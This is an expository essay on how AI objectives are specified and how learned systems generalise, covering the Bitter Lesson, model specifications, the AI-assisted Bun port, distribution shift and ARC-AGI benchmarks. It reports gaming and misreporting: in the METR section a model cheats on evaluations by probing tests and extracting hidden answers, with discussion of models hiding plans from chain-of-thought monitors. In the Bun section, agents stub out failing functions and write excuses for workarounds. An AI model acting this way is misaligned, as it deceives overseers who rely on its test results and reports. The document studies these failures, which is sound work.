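In the influential essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, warns researchers against putting such knowledge into their machines. He argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. In his view, the added knowledge helps at first and is satisfying to put in, but later it holds the program back because it makes the method more complicated and less able to use extra computation.

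His evidence comes from four fields. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go programs followed the same course twenty years later, but also learned from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

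One could object that all the choices in the table above are themselves human knowledge, and Sutton partly concedes this. He notes that vision networks still had convolution and certain invariances built in, such as that a cat is a cat wherever it sits in the picture. He also wants people to build in "meta-methods" that can discover complicated things on their own, but people have to invent those methods. Even AlphaZero was given the rules of its games.

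Developments since 2019 have mostly supported Sutton's view of built-in subject knowledge. The transformer, which lacks convolution's fixed assumptions about images, now does well on images, text and tables. Goldblum and colleagues cite a finding that transformers can learn to respect certain symmetries better than networks with those symmetries built in. They also mention a near state-of-the-art vision model whose architecture fits in 280 characters of code, though the code relies on a large software library and the model still needs its training data.

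Even with more computation, engineers still have to decide what the goal is. In all four fields Sutton discusses, people could define success fairly easily, such as a won game, a correct transcript or the right label on a picture. His lesson is about how best to reach a goal once someone has set it, so it helps much less where the goal is hard to state.

### When the objective is not what people meant

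Suppose the post office trains its digit reader to make as few errors as possible. Misreading the first digit of a postcode may send a letter to the wrong end of the country, while misreading the last digit may send it only to the wrong street. The usual loss function gives both errors the same weight. A reader that misreads nine first digits therefore scores better than one that misreads ten last digits, although the post office would prefer the second.

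What people want is often hard to measure, so they measure something that usually goes along with it. For example, they might count errors because deliveries usually improve as errors fall. But a system can sometimes improve the measurement without improving what people wanted, and a more capable system is likely to have more ways to do that.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of software task it can complete half the time. Length here means how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

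On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to expose information about the tests that would determine whether it had succeeded. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR classes this as cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness.

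METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because this removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art.

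This happened during an evaluation, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating. But the model could pass the tests without doing the task, and the estimate changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored those cases. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so specifying the task better may be part of the remedy. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR states that the review didn't change any of its conclusions.

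Engineers also have to decide what to leave out of an objective. If they add a penalty whenever a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", reveals a plan to cheat, the model could learn to keep the plan out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. The people monitoring it would then lose one of their best warnings. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought.

### Writing down how a model should behave

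Checkmate is a clear test of success in chess, but no automatic test can score all of a chat assistant's work, which includes giving medical information, telling jokes and helping with a difficult letter to a relative. The large developers now write long documents about how their models should behave and use them in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

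OpenAI's goals for its models can conflict. According to its *Model Spec* (2025), they include being useful to developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. The document deals with conflicts partly through a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the order of authority as Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline. No instruction in a conversation can override a Root rule. If a developer limits a homework app to mathematics, a pupil should not be able to lift the limit by asking for a history essay.

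The same notes list principles for models that act on a person's behalf. The model should stay within a scope the user has agreed to, as a consultant would, and should prefer reversible actions. OpenAI keeps revising the document, and an August 2026 update clarified, among other things, how a model should respond to a question that rests on a false assumption.

A programmer who writes a rule into ordinary software can expect the machine to apply it every time. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, but training has to turn that description into behaviour, and it does so imperfectly. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance with the document was 72 per cent for GPT-4o and 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, the highest of the six models it reported. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 87 per cent.

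*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and it has a crucial role in their training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document to generate artificial training examples and to rank the model's responses. The document is 84 pages long, and its main intended reader is Claude itself, according to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues).

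An episode before the text was published confirmed that the model had learned it in training. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own values. The document was not in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. An Anthropic employee then confirmed that the company had used it in training.

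SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution partly because Claude had trouble applying the old guidelines to new situations. The new version keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons, but otherwise relies more on principles and the reasons behind them. This is close to Turing's point that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality. Anthropic hopes that a model that has learned the reasons will extend them sensibly to cases the company didn't foresee. That seems a reasonable design to me, but only testing the model on such cases can show whether it works.

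### From steps to checks

Engineers need to write down much less when they can check results automatically. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) argues that the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job in the 1980s was whether somebody could specify its steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. For learned systems, he thinks the best predictor is whether somebody can verify the results. Without such a check, engineers have to rely on weaker methods such as imitation, or hope that skill learned on other tasks will carry over. Karpathy uses this to explain why language models have advanced quickly in mathematics and programming but more slowly on work that needs strategy or common sense.

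A check is still a specification, and it can have gaps. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of names, and tests only whether the output is in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name passes, because an empty list is never out of order. The tester has to add a second check, that the output contains exactly the same names as the input. Together, these two checks cover everything that matters about the answer, but very few jobs are that easy to specify.

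Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes what checks can achieve on a large project. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and Sumner wrote its first version in the language Zig. In Zig, programmers must release each piece of memory themselves once it is no longer needed. Forgetting to release it wastes memory, and releasing it twice can crash the program. Bun's team kept finding such bugs. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of them automatically, so moving to Rust would replace part of the care required of programmers with a check.

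Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate it by hand. He used AI agents, mostly copies of a then unreleased Anthropic model, and after 11 days had a translation that passed all the tests. Up to 64 agents ran at once, and the computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

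Before the model rewrote Bun, he spent about three hours working out with it how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and had the result written up as a guide. The agents then compiled a list of how long each piece of memory had to last, and he read both documents himself. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

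The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged against the new version. On one Linux system, they made 1,386,826 separate checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he confirmed the tests were running before he accepted the new code.

Sumner also watched the agents and read their output for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one stage he wanted every part of the program to compile, so the agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. This met the stated goal but defeated its purpose, as the name-deleting program does. The agents also wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed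 a paragraph to justify it.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and most of these details come from him alone. Willison (2026) provides some outside support. He searched the copy of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code on his computer and found an unreleased version of Bun, along with the names of 563 Rust files. So the new version was in everyday use, though this doesn't show how much human work went into it.

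The port is a very favourable case for specifying a program by checks. The old program already defined what the new one should do, down to small details, and people had spent years writing it and its tests. Someone who wants a program that has no earlier version has to decide all those details or leave them to the agents.

Even with so much to check against, the new version introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. In one, an agent put in a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit and crashed. Bun's team now also continuously runs a program that generates inputs for the parts of Bun that read code and data files. By July it had tried 100 billion inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes for people to review.

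## Why can a learned system fail in a new situation?

Learned systems often fail in new situations because doing well on a set of examples doesn't guarantee doing well on others. Similarly, the Rust version of Bun matched the old program on everything the tests covered but differed from it elsewhere.

### Double it, up to a limit of 10

In the doubling model's three examples, 1 gives 2, 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 6. Both "double it" and "double it, up to a limit of 10" fit these examples perfectly. For an input of 8, the first rule gives 16 and the second gives 10, and the examples aren't enough to determine which is right. Adding examples for 4 and 5 wouldn't help, because the rules differ only above 5.

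If the numbers are prices for apples at £2 a kilo, 8 kilos cost £16. If they are parking charges of £2 an hour with a daily cap of £10, 8 hours cost £10. Somebody who knew the numbers came from a car park might well suspect a cap, but only because of what they already knew about other car parks.

The model y = w·x can't represent a cap, so it would output 16 at the car park too. A bigger network could represent either rule, and many stranger ones. Its output for an input of 8 would depend on its inductive bias and perhaps on the random numbers it started from.

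### What counts as new

A situation can be new in several ways, and they cause different kinds of trouble.

| Kind of novelty | On the road | In language |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, but present in the training data | A horse and cart on a main road | An obscure legal term |
| A new combination of familiar parts | A lorry carrying a load of traffic lights | The verb "outgorbacheved" |
| A value outside the range in training | Thicker fog than on any training drive | A sum with longer numbers than any in training |
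| A changed rule | A country that switches the side it drives on | A word that has come to mean its opposite |
| Something nobody thought to describe | A delivery robot on a crossing, for a system older than such robots | "Covid", for a model whose training text ends in 2018 |

The training data do contain the right answer for a rare case, but it has very little influence on training. If a situation makes up one example in 100,000, getting it wrong every time adds only 0.001 percentage points to the system's error rate.

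A changed rule is hard to notice because the input may look the same as before. On 3 September 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. A self-driving car trained on data from the day before would have driven on the wrong side of familiar roads.

The kinds also overlap. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, the psychologist Marcus quotes the computer scientist Phil Koopman on a crash that involved an overturned double trailer. Koopman said that the car's system had not been trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer, and that the trailer's lights were in unusual positions. A human driver, he said, would have seen that something big was in the road. One could call this situation a new combination of familiar parts, or something nobody thought to include.

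Strictly speaking, nearly every input is new. If each of the digit reader's 784 squares can take 256 shades, the number of possible images has 1,889 digits, and two people's 7s will almost never match exactly. The digit reader still gets about nine in ten right because most of those differences don't affect its scores much. Whether a difference matters depends on how the system represents the input.

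*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) defines a "training space" for networks whose inputs are lists of yes/no features. An input is inside this space if each of its feature values occurred in the training examples, even if the combination never did, and outside it if any value never occurred.

Suppose engineers train a network on even numbers and then give it a 7. Whether 7 falls outside the training space depends on how they encode the numbers. In binary, every training example ends in 0, but 7 is 111, so its last digit puts it outside. If they instead enter each number as a single quantity, 7 is inside the training space because it lies between 6 and 8.

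### What a good test score guarantees

Let P be the training distribution and f the learned system. Write ℓ for the loss on a single case, which here is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error on P is

R(f, P) = the average of ℓ(f(X), Y), where the input X and its correct answer Y come from P

If Q is the distribution of cases in actual use, R(f, Q) is the same average over cases from Q. The two averages can differ a lot even though f stays the same. Suppose the digit reader misreads 1 per cent of ordinary digits and 40 per cent of crossed 7s, and that crossed 7s make up 0.1 per cent of the digits on American forms and 8 per cent of those on French envelopes. Its error is then 1.04 per cent on the forms and 4.1 per cent on the envelopes.

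Testing on held-back examples estimates only R(f, P). D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such a test gives a guarantee about average performance on future data from the training distribution.

The usual theorems have the same limit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state a standard one for a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits all its examples. If the rule takes k bits to write down and there are n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

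R(f, P) ≤ (k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

A rule of 1,000 bits that fits 100,000 examples therefore has an error of at most 0.7 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. The proof works because a bad rule is unlikely to fit many random examples. A rule that is wrong on 1 per cent of cases from P, for instance, has only about one chance in 23,000 of fitting 1,000 of them. But a rule that is wrong only on cases that never occur in P will fit every example, however many the engineers collect.

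In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that also covers Q, for problems with yes/no answers:

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + d(P, Q) + λ

The term d is the largest difference between how often two rules disagree on P and how often they disagree on Q, over all pairs of rules the learner could have chosen. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on P and Q that any one of these rules achieves. It is large if the correct answers have changed, as in Sweden, and measuring it requires some correct answers from Q.

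The bound therefore gives conditions under which skill carries over to new cases, but it can't supply information that the examples lack. At the two-lamp traffic light, the rules "go whenever green is on" and "go when green is on and red is off" always give the same answer in training. If Q consists entirely of broken lights, they always give different answers, so d is 1. The bound then allows an error of 100 per cent, so it doesn't rule out any result.

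### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works in training because it relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink markings. Doctors had drawn these around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the markings were good evidence in the training pictures. But if a clinic uses the network to help make that judgment, nobody will have drawn the markings yet.

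Learners often adopt shortcuts because shortcuts are simple. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a machine must accept strings made of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Among strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so the rule "accept 01 and 0011" works perfectly on them. That rule can be shorter than one that counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

### Fifty copies of the same network

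Sometimes the training data contain no misleading clue but still don't determine the answer. D'Amour and colleagues call a training set-up "underspecified" when it can produce many systems that score equally well on tests but behave differently elsewhere.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Early case counts therefore fit both settings equally well, but in the model about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first setting, and under 5 per cent with the second. In the researchers' own simulations, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the value of D at which training started.

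Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, changing only the random seed. On ordinary photographs held back from training, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on pixelated ones, so an engineer could not have used the first score to pick the copy that handled pixelation best.

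However, the fall from 76 to 20 per cent is much bigger than the differences between copies. Underspecification can explain why identical training produced different results on the pixelated pictures, but not why all 50 copies did badly. A larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, scored 55.5 per cent on the same pictures, and its copies varied less. Both models are old now, and the larger one's results already suggest that broader training helps.

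The problem also appeared in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers made ten copies of the system, and the copies differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

### Running past the coin

A system can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent (the program that controls the player) starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward.

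In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward gave neither an advantage.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider it potentially more dangerous, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than a clumsy one. "Goal" here describes what the behaviour achieves, and several descriptions may fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for a wall at the end of the level, though further tests supported "go right".

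In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the engineers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

A third agent earned rewards only for opening chests with keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

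The CoinRun agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of training levels was enough to prepare an agent for coins anywhere. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to seek the coin by practising further on the changed levels, without any reward information from them. Moving some coins is the easiest of these repairs, but somebody has to suspect beforehand that the coin's position might matter.

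### Seven million small programs

Outsiders usually can't tell how new a test case is to a large commercial model, because they don't know what was in its training data. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) avoided this problem by using a set of formulas small enough to list completely. They generated about 7 million distinct formulas in one variable, each with up to six operations such as addition, sine or square root. They gave a transformer 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from a formula, and it had to write a formula that reproduced them all.

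The researchers measured how far apart the formulas were in two ways, by their written structure and by the shape of their curves. For each measure, they trained models on formulas from the central region, which held 80 per cent of the total, and tested the models in both the central and outer regions.

When the outer formulas had unfamiliar curves, the model solved 13.1 per cent at the first attempt in both regions. When they had unfamiliar structures, its success rate fell from 18.8 to 13.0 per cent, a relative drop of about 30 per cent. These transformers could produce new behaviour from familiar constructions, but had more trouble putting together new constructions.

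In a separate test, every kind of formula could occur in training and only the frequencies changed. A model trained on a sample chosen for varied curves solved 30.5 per cent of similar test problems but only about 10 per cent of problems from two other samples. A model trained on a mixture varied in both structure and curves solved about 19 per cent on all three. The broader training therefore gave more even results across the three samples but a lower score than the first model's best.

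Larger models did better throughout, but each further improvement of the same size required multiplying the computation, and the gap for new structures did not close. The results are good evidence that the two kinds of novelty differ. But the largest model had only eight layers, and none of the models could reason in steps before answering, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap is in today's models.

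### Hiding part of the working

Yang and colleagues studied models that work in steps. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes all its working in one text. A recursive model starts a new text for each sub-problem, solves it there and passes back only the answer. To compute add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step, both kinds of model double 2 to get 4, square 4 to get 6 (the last digit of 16), and add 1 to get 7. While the recursive model squares the 4, it has no access to the rest of the problem.

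The researchers used the same six-layer transformer for both methods, trained it on problems whose full working took up to 595 tokens, and then tested it on longer ones.

| Length of working, relative to the training limit | Recursive | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
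| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Beyond twice the training length, ordinary chain of thought did no better than guessing one digit out of ten, which would score about 10 per cent. A test limited to the training lengths would have shown no difference between the methods.

To find out what the failing model had learned, the researchers planted shortcuts in its training problems. In one set, a value from deep in the working always equalled the final answer. They then broke this link in the test. Accuracy with ordinary chain of thought fell from 100 to 7.0 per cent, and the model gave the planted value in 92.7 per cent of cases. The recursive model scored 87.3 per cent. Across six such experiments, ordinary chain of thought got between 0.3 and 14.7 per cent right and followed the shortcut in roughly 70 to 99 per cent of cases. Most of its errors came from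 applying a rule that had always worked in training.

The test favoured the recursive model because the researchers planted clues that it had no access to. Building the model also required knowing how the task divides into parts. Its advantage depends on those parts being familiar, and its accuracy fell on the longest problems, where some sub-problems were longer than any in training. Still, the experiment shows a limit to Sutton's advice to rely on general methods and more computation. Enough data made the built-in structure unnecessary within the training range, but the structure accounted for most of the difference in performance beyond it.

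### Marcus's even numbers

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks are bad at outliers, meaning cases far from their training examples. In his best-known experiment, he trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. When he trained it on all 1,024 of them, it learned the task easily. When he trained it only on the even ones, which all end in 0, it failed on odd numbers because it kept putting a 0 at the end. Changing the number of units or layers, the learning rate, or the order of the examples made no difference.

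The training rule explains why. As in the doubling model, the slope for a connection includes the input as a factor. If the last input digit is 0 in every example, the slope for its connections is always 0, so training never changes them. Training also adjusts each output digit's connections using only that digit's own error. The correct last output was 0 in every example, so training pushed that output towards 0, and learning to copy the other nine digits had no effect on it.

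Marcus grants that the network's answer is a reasonable conclusion from its examples, but says that people draw a different one. When he informally asked adults, they consistently copied the final 1. He also argues that more examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because a network of this sort could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) later proved the limitation formally and found that adding layers does not by itself overcome it.

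Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, also described a system that could correctly add as many as six 1s but went wrong with seven or more. He has since extended the argument to language models. People can understand Steven Pinker's sentence about Yeltsin, who "outgorbacheved Gorbachev", because the rule for adding "-ed" works on any verb, however odd it sounds. Marcus similarly wants a car to have a general rule against running into big things, whichever way up they are.

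Defenders of large models reply that very broad training turns many outliers into familiar cases. The copying network no longer has difficulty with odd numbers once its examples include them. Training data drawn from much of the internet includes verbs made from surnames, and probably pictures of overturned lorries. Voigt and colleagues support this point, although they are sceptical about what it proves. They argue that with so much data, almost any benchmark problem is much closer to something in the training set, so apparent reasoning is often interpolation between known cases. This may not matter to someone who just needs a correct answer.

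A system's architecture also affects how it handles new situations. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying in one place can carry over to another. This was impossible for the separate outputs in Marcus's network. The modular adder is a transformer, and it got sums right that were missing from its training, but only because each of the 113 numbers had appeared in other sums. It would have learned nothing about a symbol that never appeared in training.

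Marcus was right about the networks he tested, but his broader claim is harder to assess. He writes that the techniques of generative AI will fail "far enough" from the trained examples, but unless somebody measures that distance, the claim can fit any result, because a case can be called near if the system succeeds and far if it fails. Collecting more data has limits too. More data from before September 1967, when Sweden switched to driving on the right, would not have taught a car to do so there, and no collection can include what nobody has yet met or imagined.

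### How written programs fail

Ordinary programs handle some kinds of novelty well. A programmer defines an operation for a whole class of inputs, so it works even on inputs the program has never received. Marcus gives the example of a processor's copy instruction, which copies 11111111 correctly even if it has never handled a string that ends in 1. A calculator can multiply large numbers it has never multiplied, provided they fit in its memory.

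When the programmer's assumptions stop holding, a written program often fails with an error message or falls back on a default. A program that tries to divide by zero usually stops, and a booking form rejects 31 February. Many traffic signals have a separate monitor that checks for forbidden combinations of lamps and switches the junction to flashing lights if it finds one. Its designers had to anticipate red and green showing together, but not every fault that could cause it.

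Stopping with an error isn't always safe, though. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket flew with guidance software from the slower Ariane 4. The software tried to store a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed as a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large, so the software reported an error and shut down. The backup unit ran the same code and also shut down. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight.

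Some written programs also give wrong answers without warning. One that stores years as two digits may calculate in 2000 that a person born in 1960 is −60 years old. A programmer can prevent this with a simple check that ages are never negative, because the programmer knows in advance which ages are impossible.

Such a check is harder to write for a learned system, because an ordinary classifier's answer has the same form whether the input is a digit or a coffee stain. Its stated confidence may not help either. To turn the digit reader's scores into probabilities, engineers can raise e to the power of each score and divide each result by the total, as language models do for words. Suppose the score for 7 is 3 higher than the score for 1 and the other digits are far behind. The reader then gives 7 a probability of about 95 per cent. If a new scanner records every square as twice as dark, the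 gap doubles to 6 (leaving aside the constant b), and the probability rises to 99.8 per cent. It rises even though the scanner has added no information about the digit and has only moved the input further from the training examples.

Engineers can add checks for unfamiliar inputs, and they can train a model to decline to answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked about an unknown sportsman. But when a model learns from examples when to decline, that behaviour can also fail in situations unlike them.

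## How do current models do on tasks made to be new?

A correct answer from a large commercial model is hard to interpret because the model's training data is vast and mostly secret. The model may have worked out the answer, or its training data may have contained that answer or a very similar one.

Contamination occurs when training data include test questions or close copies of them. One way to detect it is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that a team did this in 2024 for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and found gaps of up to 8 per cent for some models. In another experiment the paper mentions, reordering the options in a multiple-choice test cut accuracy by up to 13 per cent. The original scores therefore overstated the models' skill, but most of that skill remained after the changes.

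However, fresh questions of a familiar kind are only slightly new. To make tasks newer, designers keep them secret, invent rules that exist nowhere else, or pose problems that nobody has solved yet.

### Skill, and how cheaply a system acquires it

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made the case for such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of a machine's intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or giving the machine enough practice. AlphaZero's skill at chess, for example, came from 44 million practice games and was no use for anything else.

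Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill "over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the system starts with, experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the practice falls short of settling what to do in the test. His formula averages over many tasks a ratio of this form:

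generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

If two systems end up equally skilled, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less is the more intelligent. Chollet expressed all three quantities in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which Goldblum and colleagues also used. Nobody can compute it exactly in general, so the formula can guide the design of tests but can't be used to calculate intelligence.

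Chollet also wanted the tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the system, a stricter requirement he called "developer-aware generalization". An engineer who knows that a car will be tested on Swedish roads after the 1967 switch to driving on the right can have it practise driving on that side. The car may then pass on roads it has never seen, but it was the engineer who adapted to the change.

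### Puzzles with coloured squares

Chollet's paper introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colours. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the first grids might contain green loops and the second grids the same loops filled with yellow. The solver then has to fill the loops in the new grid and leave any open curves unfilled. As with the two lamps, the examples fit more than one rule, so the solver needs a preference for rules that people find natural.

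The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes their history. People need about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the original set. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models bigger hardly helped. Scores rose in 2024, when a competition entry reached 53.5 per cent by training further on the test puzzles' own examples. They rose again with models such as OpenAI's o3, which reason at length before they answer.

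ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but required several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds for each puzzle. o3 scored 3.0 per cent that spring, and the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives 60 per cent as the average for members of the public. By December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent for a system that repeatedly refined answers from Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent at a cost of $1.90 a puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent.

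Within about fifteen months, a test designed to resist practice went from nearly impossible to nearly solved. The foundation suspects that practice contributed a lot to this. A developer can ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times would produce such a wide range of puzzles that any hidden one would be similar to something in training. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it believes this happened with both sets of puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally".

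Its evidence includes an example from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test prompt contained grids of integers but didn't name ARC-AGI or mention which integer stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code that ARC uses. Gemini had evidently learned the format, unsurprisingly, since many public web pages discuss it. The example doesn't show how much of the model's score came from practice with the format, but it illustrates why Chollet's demand about developers is hard to meet. Hiding the puzzles prevents a model from memorising their answers, but anyone who has seen the public ones can still produce a million more like them.

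### Games without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to make practice less useful. It consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a square, depending on the game. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't help. The player has to discover what the keys do, what the things on the screen are, and what counts as winning.

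One game, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, s5i5, clicking on controls extends, retracts or rotates coloured mechanisms. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic interaction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". As a practical check for novelty, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

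Only 25 of the games are public, and these are easier than the rest. Another 55 are "semi-private", meaning the foundation uses them to test commercial models through the providers' servers and accepts a small risk of leaks. It keeps the last 55 for a competition and guards them more closely. By design, the hidden games use many mechanics that do not appear in the public ones.

A machine earns full credit for finishing a level if it takes no more actions than a typical successful person. Otherwise, its credit is the human count divided by the machine's count, squared. If the human baseline is 20 actions, a machine that takes 40 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 200 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Time spent thinking between actions does not affect the score.

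The foundation got the baselines by inviting members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, without telling them that the games had anything to do with AI. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt, usually of no more than 20 minutes. A game stayed in the set only if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. It was originally the second-best player's count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck.

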